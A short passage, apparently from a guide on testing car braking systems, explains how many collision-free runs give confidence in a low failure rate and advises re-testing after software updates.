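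If a car fails in 5 per cent of braking runs, it has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 59 runs without a collision, so 59 clean runs are reasonable evidence that its failure rate is lower than that. After 20 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be 14 per cent. The 59 runs cover only one set of conditions, so the tester should do them in the worst combination of darkness, distance and flash pattern from the recorded films, then make fewer runs in the others.

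A software update can change any of these results. The manufacturer can easily repeat the first five checks on the recorded films after each update, and should test on the track again whenever a result changes.
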